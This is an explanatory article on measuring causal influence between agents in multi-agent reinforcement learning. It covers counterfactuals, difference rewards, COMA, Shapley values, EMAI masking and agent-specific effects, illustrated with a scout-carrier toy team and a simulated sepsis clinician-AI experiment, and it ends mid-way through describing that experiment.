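# Measuring Causal Influence Between Agents to Explain How a Team Coordinates

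## What does it mean for one agent to influence another?

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents, such as robots, game-playing programs or chatbots with tools, that act in the same environment. When the agents work as a team, an observer can usually log every move and message and whether the team succeeded, but the log does not show who caused what. Two robots that turn left together may be a leader and a follower, or both may have detected the same obstacle. To try to tell such cases apart, researchers measure causal influence. They change one agent's action in a model, a simulator or a rerun of the task, then compare what the teammates do, or what the team achieves, with and without the change.

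According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis's work in the 1970s popularized the view that "c caused e" means, roughly, that e would not have happened without c. Decades of argument have since cast doubt on any version that simple. One of the refinements, the structural causal model, underlies much of the work on AI teams.

### Agents, policies and trajectories

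Most of the measures come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from numerical rewards in a shared environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the cooperative case. The environment has a state, meaning the full facts of the situation, and each agent typically observes only part of it. At each step, all the agents choose actions simultaneously. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the agents' combined actions, and the team receives a single numerical reward. Every agent learns from this shared reward, so an agent can receive a reward that its own actions did nothing to produce.

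An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each of its actions in each situation. Because the agent cannot observe the whole state, its situation is normally the history of its own observations and actions. Amato writes the policy of agent $i$ as $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$ given history $h_i$. The probability that the team takes a particular combination of actions is the product of these individual probabilities, which means that the agents do not react to one another within a single step. One agent can affect another's behaviour only through something the other observes later, unless the designers let one agent move first.

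A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. It is the raw material for everything that follows.

### A scout, a carrier and a bystander

A toy example with three agents illustrates the concepts. A crate is on the left or the right with equal probability. The scout sees the crate and moves to the same side. The carrier sees only the scout's move, which it copies with probability 0.9; otherwise it goes the other way. The bystander chooses a side by tossing a coin, and its move affects nothing. The team earns a reward of 1 if the carrier goes to the crate's side and 0 otherwise, so the team succeeds in 90% of runs.

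Real trained agents have ended up in much the same arrangement. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a game called *Cleanup*, where apples give reward and each agent sees only the area around itself. They gave one agent an extra reward for influencing the others. That agent learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. A second agent, with the apple outside its field of view, could therefore treat the first one's movement as a sign that an apple was there, and its planned actions shifted accordingly. (Agents in *Cleanup* collect their own individual rewards, unlike the scout's team.)

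### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. His example of an association is that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which a shop can see in its sales data. An example of an intervention question is what would happen if the shop doubled its price. The shop cannot answer this from past sales alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question about one headache that has already gone.

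In the toy team, the scout and the carrier end up on the same side in 90% of observed runs. We can't tell from this figure which agent influences the other, because each agent's position predicts the other's equally well. The figure would also be the same if the carrier ignored the scout and had its own, slightly unreliable view of the crate.

An intervention sets an agent's action from outside, regardless of what the agent would have chosen, so it can show which agent influences the other. If we force the scout to go left, the carrier follows it 90% of the time, wherever the crate is. But the scout still goes left in only half the runs when we force the carrier left, because the scout looks at the crate and not at the carrier.

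A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in one recorded run if something in it had been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which concern events that have already occurred, from questions about interventions, which usually concern future events.

The three can sound like rewordings of one another, but they can have three different answers. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use a worker who is hard-working or lazy with equal chance and who may go to university before applying for a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. In one equilibrium of this game (a pattern from which neither side gains by departing alone), lazy workers never study, half of the hard workers do, and the firm hires every graduate. The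 arithmetic then runs as follows:

- Someone observed at university must be a hard worker, and so ends up with 5 − 1 = 4.
- Someone forced to go could be of either type, and so ends up with 3.5 on average.
- Someone who in fact stayed away is lazy with probability 2/3. Had that person gone, the expected payoff would have been about 3.33.

Hammond and colleagues also separate interventions that the agents can adapt to from interventions that they cannot. Suppose an experimenter makes the scout move at random for one run. The carrier still copies the scout, because its policy has not changed. If the scout moved at random from then on and the carrier could retrain, copying would no longer help, and the carrier might well stop. Influence measures for trained teams generally hold the policies fixed, so they describe the current team and may not predict well how it would behave after adapting.

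### The structural causal model

A structural causal model turns these questions into calculations. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has background variables that come from outside, a probability distribution over them, and one function for each remaining variable. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its share of the background noise. All the chance is in the background. For the scout and the carrier, two lines are enough:

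    scout   := crate
    carrier := scout if N = copy, the other side if N = flip

The background variables are the crate's side, which is left or right with equal probability, and N, which is "copy" with probability 0.9 and "flip" with probability 0.1.

An intervention replaces one line with a constant, say scout := right, and leaves the other line alone. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the same replacement made with the same draw of the noise. Hammond and colleagues give the standard method, which is to infer what one can about the noise from the record, make the change, and recompute.

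In a run where the crate was on the left and both agents went left, the carrier matched the scout, so N must have been "copy". Had the scout gone right, the carrier would have gone right too, and the team would have failed. That is certain for this run, whereas an experimenter who forces the scout to the wrong side in a new run can expect failure only 90% of the time. In one of the unlucky runs, the crate and the scout were on the left and the carrier was on the right. Here N was "flip", so had the scout gone to the wrong side, the carrier would have gone to the correct one and the team would have succeeded. Cases like this are the reason to ask about particular runs, because an average over many runs hides them.

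Longer tasks work the same way. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) give each state and action in a run its own equation and noise term, so a single draw of all the noise terms determines the whole trajectory.

The counterfactual answer depends on the equations, not only on the probabilities they produce. Suppose a different carrier draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1. If the scout went left, this carrier goes left when U is below 0.9; if the scout went right, it goes left only when U is below 0.1. It also ends up on the scout's side 90% of the time, so forcing the scout left or right would not distinguish it from the original. But in the run where both went left, we know only that U was below 0.9. Had the scout gone right, this carrier would have followed with probability 8/9, rather than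 with certainty like the original.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels undetermined. Pearl gives the example of a drug trial, where nobody can rerun the experiment on the treated patients to find out how they would have fared without the drug. Software agents are easier to study. Jaques and colleagues point out that they built the networks themselves, know all the inputs and can store the values at every step, so they have no hidden variables to infer.

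### Three quantities an observer may want

"Influence" can refer to at least three different things, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing them up.

Jaques and colleagues measure influence on behaviour, which is how much one agent's action changes the probabilities of a teammate's actions. They frame it as a question from the influencing agent about its teammate j: "How would j's action change if I had acted differently in this situation?" They call this comparison counterfactual, but in a looser sense than the one above, because they hold the recorded situation fixed and compare the probabilities of j's next action without also fixing the random draw behind the action j took. The quantity doesn't measure success, and Jaques and colleagues accept that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way.

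Effect on outcome is how much one agent's action changes the team's result, directly or indirectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant together treat a patient with sepsis over many steps. In one run, the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation.

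That figure does not explain how the change would have helped. Vasopressors might have been the better treatment, or the switch might have led the clinician and the AI to make better choices afterwards. The agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. In the sepsis run, Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of the effect to how the clinician and the AI would have responded, and the other 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

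The split matters most when someone wants to hold an agent responsible. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that suggests a treatment, after which the patient does badly. If a different suggestion would have led to a better result only because the clinician would have reacted differently, it is misleading to conclude that the AI picked the worse treatment. They also distinguish their measure from that of Jaques and colleagues, because theirs counts a change in a teammate's behaviour only to the extent that it alters the outcome.

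In the toy team, an agent's influence on its teammates can differ greatly from its effect on the outcome. The carrier has a large effect on the outcome but no influence on anyone's behaviour. The scout never touches the crate, so it affects the outcome only by influencing the carrier. If the bystander copied the scout instead of tossing a coin, the scout would influence the bystander too, but the team's results would stay the same.

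### Influence graphs

An influence graph is a diagram with agents as nodes and arrows weighted by the estimated influence of one agent on another. The same information fits in a square table, where the entry in row i and column j is agent i's influence on agent j. Older "coordination graphs" record only whether one agent's actions matter to another. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) argue in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents are often not strictly independent, so such a graph can link an agent to every other agent. Weights are then needed, they say, to distinguish strong dependence from trivial dependence.

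They also hold that no single quantity expresses influence, because the right choice depends on the use. The choice of measure changes which arrows appear in the graph. If the arrows stand for influence on behaviour, the toy team's graph has exactly one, from the scout to the carrier. Pieroth and colleagues' own measure is the largest difference one agent's choice of action can make to another agent's expected reward. In a team with a single shared reward, all agents have the same expected reward, so every arrow that leaves a given agent has the same weight. Under this measure, the carrier has equally thick arrows to the scout and the bystander, even though neither ever reacts to the carrier.

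Anyone who knows the rules of the toy team would probably say that the scout leads, the carrier follows and the bystander is a free-rider (a "lazy agent" in the machine-learning literature), meaning that it shares the team's reward without contributing to it. These roles are harder to infer from the arrows alone, because the carrier is a follower in one graph and influences every other agent in the other. Even calling the scout a leader is open to dispute, since it makes no decision of its own and only relays the crate's position, which a signal light could also do.

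## How much does the team's result depend on one agent?

The simplest way to measure an agent's effect on the outcome is to replace its actions, run the task again and see how much reward the team loses. Each replacement might be a random action, no action, or an action drawn from some policy.

The toy team of scout, carrier and bystander succeeds in 90% of runs. If an experimenter makes the scout pick its side at random, the scout still goes to the crate's side half the time, and the carrier follows it there with probability 0.9. Otherwise the team succeeds only if the carrier fails to copy the scout, which has probability 0.1. The success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, a drop of 0.4. Randomising the carrier also lowers the rate by 0.4, since a random choice between two sides is right half the time. Randomising the bystander does not change the success rate.

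These scores look sensible one by one, but they don't add up. The scout's loss and the carrier's loss sum to 0.8, yet randomising all three agents together still leaves a success rate of 0.5, so it costs only 0.4. The scout and the carrier are links in a chain. Breaking either link does all the damage there is to do, and the test charges the full amount to each of them. (The sum can also come out too low, since removing a backup agent may cost nothing.)

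The size of a score also depends on the replacement action. If the experimenter sends the scout to the wrong side every time, the carrier usually follows it there and the success rate drops to 0.1. The scout's score is now 0.8, twice the carrier's, although nothing about the team has changed. If the scout stands still instead, the score can't be calculated, because the example's rules don't cover a scout that doesn't move. A trained network would still produce some action, but its training may not have shaped that action.

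### Difference rewards and COMA

This comparison began as a way to train agents. When a whole team shares one reward, each agent learns slowly because its reward also depends on what all the others do. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (first released in 2002), addressed this problem in a data network by rewarding each router with the network's actual performance minus its performance with that router's contribution set to zero. They called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles asking what would have happened if the agent had never existed.

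Later work usually calls it a difference reward. In the form that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use, with the symbols slightly changed, it is

$$D_i = r(s, a) - r(s, (a_{-i}, c_i))$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward, $s$ is the state, $a$ is the actions of all agents, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. Agent $i$'s action does not affect the second term, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from teammates' actions.

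Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that the comparison is artificial. They zero out the agent and everything it later affects, and leave the rest of the record unchanged. They don't try to work out how the network would actually have evolved, so the altered record may describe a sequence of events that could never happen. This method is convenient for training because nobody has to rerun anything, but it is a poor basis for telling an observer what would have happened without the agent.

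The default action raises a similar problem. The choice of default matters little in training. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that the agent's reward stays aligned with the team's whichever default is used. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove a related result for agents that learn by policy gradients, which make small adjustments to the policy in the direction that raises expected reward. Subtracting a baseline that carries no information about the agent's own output changes the noise in these adjustments but not their average.

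Against a random default, the toy scout earns 0.4 for going to the correct side and −0.4 for going to the wrong one. Against a default of always going to the wrong side, it earns 0.8 and 0. The gap is 0.8 either way, so the scout would learn the same behavior. But an observer who wants to know how important the scout is would get 0.4 with the first default and 0.8 with the second.

Foerster and colleagues avoided a hand-picked default. Their training method, COMA, compares an agent's action with the average of what its own policy might have done:

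$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

$Q$ is the team's expected total future reward after the joint action $a$. A separate network, the critic, estimates it during training from the full state and every agent's actions. The sum runs over every action $a_i'$ that agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by its probability, while the teammates' actions at that step stay fixed. Foerster and colleagues used COMA to train teams of units in the video game *StarCraft*, where it outperformed the other methods they tested from the same family.

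COMA's quantity measures whether an agent's action was better or worse than its usual behaviour. It averages to zero over the agent's own policy, so an observer can't use it to measure how much the team depends on that agent. When the crate and the scout are on the left, the carrier scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for going left and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for going right. It goes left nine times out of ten, so its average score is exactly 0. The scout always goes to the crate's side, so its action never differs from its usual behaviour and it scores 0 in every run, as the bystander does.

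Holding teammates' actions fixed is also difficult when agents act one after another within a step and each observes the earlier moves, because changing an early action changes the later ones. *COSAC (2026)*, a training method for such teams, assigns credit using counterfactual continuations in which the later agents respond to the changed action.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, turned the difference reward back into a measure for observers. At every step they copy the simulator once for each agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing (a "no-op") while the others act as they had chosen. Averaging over $T$ steps gives the agent's importance:

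$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward when agent $i$ does nothing. They tested the score on a foraging game in which agents of different levels pick up food, sometimes jointly. With the levels fixed at 1, 2 and 3, the scores put the agents in the right order. In that game and in a simulated warehouse, the scores also correlated strongly with the individual rewards that the simulator records but the agents never receive.

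However, the formula compares only the rewards at the step where the replacement happens. The scout in the toy example would score 0, because replacing its move changes no reward at that step; the carrier earns the reward later. The correlation with individual rewards is little protection against this error, because in the foraging game those rewards also go to the agents that pick up the food.

### Sharing out the result with Shapley values

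Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to the adding-up problem in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time and noting how much the result improves as each agent joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average improvement over all the possible orders. As a formula, for a team $N$ of $n$ agents,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

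$S$ is a group of agents that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the team's expected reward when the agents in $S$ follow their own policies and all other agents take replacement actions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before agent $i$.

Only four cases matter for the toy team, because the bystander never changes the result. In the middle column, the replacements for the scout and the carrier both move at random. In the right-hand column, the scout's replacement goes to the wrong side, while the carrier's replacement still moves at random.

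| Agents following their own policies | Success rate, absent scout random | Success rate, absent scout goes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Neither scout nor carrier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scout only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carrier only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With random replacements, whichever of the scout and the carrier joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 0.4. The scout joins after the carrier in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The carrier's value is also 0.2, and the bystander's is 0. The three values sum to 0.4, which is what the team loses when all its agents act at random.

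This is true in general: Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full team's result and the fully replaced team's. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values (2025)* describes them as the only division that satisfies four conditions of fairness. These require, roughly, that:

- the shares add up to the total
- interchangeable agents get equal shares
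- an agent that never changes anything gets nothing
- when two games are combined, an agent's shares in them add together

The same paper gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do, so each gets a value of one third. Seat counts are a bad guide to power here, much as an agent's level of activity can be a bad guide to its importance.

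Ben-Gal and Tong prove that giving each agent a single number, even one that is fair in this sense, can produce correct totals for every possible group only if the agents never interact. In the toy team, the scout alone adds 0 and the carrier alone adds 0, but together they add 0.4, so no pair of fixed numbers can fit all three results. The scout's value of 0.2 is the average of the 0 it adds alone and the 0.4 it adds when it joins the carrier, and the scout doesn't add 0.2 to any group.

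Shapley values also depend on the choice of replacement action. In the right-hand column of the table, the scout's replacement action is to go the wrong way. If the carrier joins first, it follows the scout, and the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If it joins after the scout, the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. These changes of −0.4 and +0.4 cancel out, so the carrier's Shapley value is now 0, while the scout's is 0.4. The carrier's share of the credit fell from half to none only because the experimenter changed what the *scout* does when absent.

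### An early application to trained teams

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used Shapley values to explain teams of reinforcement-learning agents. An exact calculation for $n$ agents has to evaluate up to $2^n$ groups, each over many runs because the tasks involve chance. Heuillet and colleagues instead sampled random groups that included the agent of interest. For each group, they ran one episode with the agent and another with it replaced, then recorded the difference in team reward. They estimated the agent's Shapley value by averaging these differences, typically over 1,000 pairs of episodes. With that many pairs per agent, the calculation for five agents in the apple-gathering game *Harvest* still took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

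They simulated an agent's absence in three ways: the agent repeated the actions of a randomly chosen teammate, acted at random, or did nothing.

Their simpler environment had three predators chasing a faster prey. When all the predators had the same speed, some still caught the prey far more often than others, and the Shapley values ranked them in the same order as their catches. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, faster predators had higher values. With so few agents, the researchers could also calculate exact values to check the sampled estimates. The estimates were off by 5% on average when the speeds were equal. When the speeds differed, they were off by 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose true value was so close to zero that a tiny error was a large percentage of it. Catches are an imperfect measure of contribution, because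 a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate may contribute a lot and catch nothing.

In *Harvest*, agents collect apples but must leave some on each tree or the tree stops producing. Five of the six agents had nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth had a value near zero. Recordings showed the sixth agent wandering, harvesting nothing and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it, the team's reward stayed at around 450 and the other agents' values barely changed. This is better evidence than the match with catches because the researchers used the score to predict the effect of changing the team, then made the change.

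The values depended heavily on the choice of stand-in. In *Harvest*, values with inactive stand-ins differed from those with a teammate's actions by 73.1 reward units on average. For comparison, an equal split of 450 among the five productive agents would give each 90. Values from random actions differed from those with a teammate's actions by only 20.5 units. Heuillet and colleagues explain that agents moving without purpose disrupt the game, for instance by stripping trees, and conclude that doing nothing is the most faithful replacement.

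The gap probably has another cause as well. Shapley values divide up the difference between the full team's reward and the reward of a team in which every agent has been replaced. If the replacements stand still, they harvest nothing, so the full 450 is divided. If they move at random, they pick some apples by chance, which leaves less to divide. If so, neither set of values is more faithful than the other, because they compare the trained agents with different baselines.

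Having an agent do nothing also has practical drawbacks. Mahjoub and colleagues note that some simulators have no "do nothing" action, and that an idle agent still appears in its teammates' observations and can block their way.

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that their Shapley values cannot explain a single episode or a particular action. Each value is an average over many runs, and they recommend using the values as a first ranking of the agents. The values belong to the intervention level of Pearl's hierarchy, so they cannot show what would have happened in one of the toy team's unlucky runs if the scout had moved differently.

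### Choosing the replacement to fit the question

In newer work on teams of language models, researchers explicitly choose what replaces an absent agent. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame? (2025)* computes Shapley values by replaying a conversation up to the absent agent's first turn. From there, it replaces the agent's actions with empty ones or with the output of a frozen reference model, or it masks the agent's messages.

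In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of replacement on the same teams. In one set of tests, an orchestrator assigned subtasks to five other agents in a planning task based on *Minecraft*. They measured how evenly importance was spread over the team, from 0 (one agent has all of it) to 1 (every agent has an equal share). The score was 0.58 when they removed agents, with importance concentrated on agents the system breaks down without, such as the orchestrator. It was 0.93 when they kept each agent's role but swapped the model behind it.

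Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Removing an agent shows how the team would do if that agent crashed, while replacing its model shows how the team would do if someone switched models to save money. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of replacement matters in practice, when picking the one agent whose instructions are most worth improving. Picking it by a Shapley score based on removal led to an average success rate of 44.2%. When they used the improved instructions as the replacement, the rate was 48.0% with a simple one-at-a-time test and 49.1% with Shapley values.

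In this experiment, the more elaborate averaging added about one point, and a suitable replacement added about four. This is one experiment, but it fits the toy example, where changing the replacement affected the scores most.

### Learning whose actions can be randomised

Shapley values take a long time to compute and give one average per agent, but an agent's importance may vary from moment to moment. A footballer, for example, matters more with the ball. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, a method that scores each agent at every step. It needs only each agent's observations and actions, not access to its neural network.

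EMAI pairs every agent in the team with a second, "masking" agent. At each step the masking agent receives the same observation as its partner and decides whether to leave the partner's action alone or to swap it for a random one. The original team's policies stay fixed. The masking agents learn together, by reinforcement learning, to randomise as many actions as they can while changing the team's reward as little as possible:

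$$\min_\theta \; \bigl|J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta)\bigr|$$

$J(\pi)$ is the team's expected reward without masking, which Chen and colleagues estimate beforehand from 500 runs, and $J(\pi^\theta)$ is its expected reward when the masking policy $\pi^\theta$ interferes. The masking agents also receive a small bonus, $\beta$, for each action they randomise, because otherwise they could achieve a perfect result by never interfering. After training, the probability of masking serves as the score. The less likely a masking agent is to randomise its partner's action in a given situation, the more important the partner is there.

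Training the masking agents jointly is meant to capture effects that appear only in combination or after a delay, which would take an enormous number of reruns to find by trial and error. In the toy team, the masking agents would randomise the bystander immediately, since that earns a bonus and doesn't reduce the team's reward. They would not mask the scout and the carrier as long as the bonus for masking both was worth less than the 0.4 of reward the team would lose. With a larger $\beta$, they would mask everyone. The scores therefore depend on the researcher's choice of $\beta$ as well as on the random replacement. Because the objective uses only the size of the change, an agent can also count as important when randomising it would make the team do better.

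Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks: three *StarCraft* battles, two football scenarios and two exercises in which agents steer particles to landmarks. In one football attack, EMAI first picked out the player carrying the ball, then the player running to receive the pass, and finally the player who scored. In a battle of 27 units against 30, it highlighted the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to half-surround the enemy.

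These step-by-step scores are more detailed than a Shapley average, but they still aren't counterfactuals about a particular run. A masking agent's decision depends on what its partner observes. In the toy team, the carrier observes the same thing in lucky and unlucky runs, so it would get the same score in both.

The main test measured fidelity, or whether the agents that a method rates as important really are. At every step, the researchers randomised the action of the agent with the highest score and measured how much the episode's reward changed. They divided this by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random, so a result of 1 is no better than guessing. EMAI had the highest fidelity on all seven tasks, beating three other methods by 11% to 118%. In the battle with 27 units, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it.

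This test repeats EMAI's own definition of importance. EMAI's masking agents learn which actions can become random with little loss of reward, and the test then checks whether making the remaining actions random causes a large loss. A good result is evidence that the training worked, which was not guaranteed, but not that random replacement is the right way to define importance. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Two of the rival methods infer importance from the internals of networks trained to play the game, and the third, StateMask, looks for the steps that matter most to a single agent. Chen and colleagues did not compare EMAI with Shapley values or with a plain rerun that replaces one agent at a time.

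Two further tests changed the observations or actions of the top-scoring agent. In the attack test, the researchers added noise to the observations of the top-scoring agent at each step, and the agent followed its usual policy using the distorted observations. The patching test aimed to improve the team's performance. The researchers stored what the important agents had observed and done in high-reward episodes. When the top-scoring agent later met a similar situation and was about to act differently, they substituted the stored action. The table shows the average change in the team's reward, with the best of the three rival methods for comparison.

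| Task | Attack: EMAI | Attack: best rival | Patch: EMAI | Patch: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, 3 against 1 and keeper | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
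| Particles, spread | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Particles, reference | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

EMAI leads in every row, so its scores carry over to changes that played no part in its training. The patching result is the more persuasive of the two. Noise in an agent's observations may make it act almost at random, which brings the attack close to the original test, whereas a patch replaces the agent's action with one that worked before. Some of the gains are unreliable, however. In the last task the average improvement from patching was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 1.11. (Chen and colleagues also surveyed 36 people about the explanations.)

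Fidelity, attack and patching all involve only the agent with the highest score at each step. They don't check the low scores, which someone looking for a free-rider would rely on.

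## How much of an action's effect passes through other agents?

When an experimenter changes one agent's action, that agent's teammates may react, and any change in the team's result includes the effects of their reactions. In the sepsis simulation of Triantafyllou and colleagues, for example, recommending treatment E instead of treatment C might save the patient because E works better, or only because the clinician would override the recommendation.

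### The total counterfactual effect

The starting point is the whole effect of the change, reactions included. Write $\tau$ for the recorded run and $Y_\tau$ for its outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action $a$ is

$$\text{TCFE}_a = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y_\tau$$

where $Y_a$ is the outcome the same run would have had with $a$ in place of the recorded action. The formula takes an average because the record usually leaves some of the random noise undetermined. In a failed run $Y_\tau$ is 0, so the effect is simply the probability that $a$ would have rescued the run.

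In the toy run where the crate was on the left and the scout and carrier both went left, sending the scout right instead would have made the team fail, so the total counterfactual effect of that change is 0 − 1 = −1.

### Three worlds with the same noise

To find the part of this effect that passes through particular teammates, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a set of "effect agents" and imagine three worlds with the same random noise:

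- In the changed world, the agent takes the alternative action and all the agents respond as they naturally would.
- In the recorded world, everything happens as it did.
- In the mixed world, the agent takes its recorded action. From the next step on, the effect agents take the actions they took in the changed world, while all other agents repeat their recorded actions.

The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed world and the recorded one:

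$$\text{ASE}^{N}_a = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mixed}(N)} \mid \tau] - Y_\tau$$

where $N$ is the set of effect agents. The alternative action never takes place in the mixed world, so it can't help or harm the patient directly. Any difference in the outcome has to come from what the effect agents do.

Suppose the carrier is the effect agent in the toy run. In the changed world, the scout and the carrier both go right. In the mixed world, the scout goes left, as it really did, and the carrier goes right, so the team fails. The carrier-specific effect is −1, which is the scout's entire effect. If the bystander is the effect agent instead, nothing changes and the effect is 0.

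In the mixed world, a clinician may treat a patient for complications that the patient has only in the changed world. No hospital could run this experiment, because it would first have to observe the same patient, with the same chance events, under the other treatment. A simulator can run it by storing the random noise and reusing it.

### Why tracing paths gives wrong answers

Statisticians could already split an effect by path. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines the effect that travels along chosen paths in a causal diagram. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes this as deactivating some of the arrows, so that they transmit the value from the world without the change while the active arrows transmit the changed value.

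This works when there is only one round of treatment. If we deactivate the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the patient's outcome and keep the arrow to the clinician active, the clinician reacts to E, but the patient gets C unless the clinician overrides it.

The same approach gives the wrong answer with two rounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a clinician who ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. A different first recommendation could change the patient's condition, and therefore the clinician's decision in the second round. That change in the decision should count as an effect through the clinician. But the deactivated arrow prevents the new recommendation from reaching the patient, so neither the patient's condition nor the clinician's decision changes, and the path-specific effect is always 0.

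Reactivating the arrow corrects the measure in this case but makes it wrong when the clinician never overrides anything. No effect can pass through this clinician's decisions, yet the patient now actually receives E. If E is the better treatment, the measure gives the clinician a positive score for its benefits.

The agent-specific effect is correct for both clinicians. The clinician who watches the patient responds to the patient's condition in the changed world, and the method transfers only the resulting actions to the mixed world. The clinician who never overrides does nothing in either world, so the mixed world ends exactly like the recorded one and the effect is 0. This calculation needs three worlds, so an ordinary path-specific effect, which compares only two, can't reproduce it.

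### Infer the noise, intervene, predict

The estimation algorithm needs a model of the environment, the policies of all the agents, and the recorded run. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of noise values that fits the record. If the patient's blood pressure fell when it had only a 10% chance of falling, for example, the noise must come from the 10% of values that produce a fall.
2. Replay the run with the alternative action and this noise, and note what the effect agents do.
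3. Replay the run again with the same noise and the recorded action. Force the effect agents to take the actions from step 2 and all other agents to repeat their recorded actions.
4. Note whether this last replay succeeds.

The estimate is the share of successful replays minus the recorded outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 draws for each estimate. To get a single answer from the record, they also had to assume noise monotonicity, a condition on how the noise determines each variable.

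Because the draws must fit the whole record, they also depend on what happened after the action. An estimate of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance of rescue given everything now known about the run, a figure that was not available to the clinician at the bedside.

### The sepsis experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the simulated patient by four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose) and by whether the patient has diabetes. Each treatment either includes or omits antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, which makes eight possible treatments. The team succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

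The clinician is also a program. The researchers trained its treatment policy on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI's on a slightly distorted version, in which antibiotics work more often and vasopressors less often than in the simulator. This gave the clinician a reason to override the AI. In 1,000 test runs the two policies had similar rates of bad outcomes, though the clinician's patients tended to leave hospital sooner. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations, and at 1 it accepts all of them.

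For each trust level, the researchers collected 100 runs in which the patient died. They tried every alternative action that either the AI or the clinician could have taken, and kept the 9,197 with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. For each of these actions, they estimated the effect that passed through the other agent.

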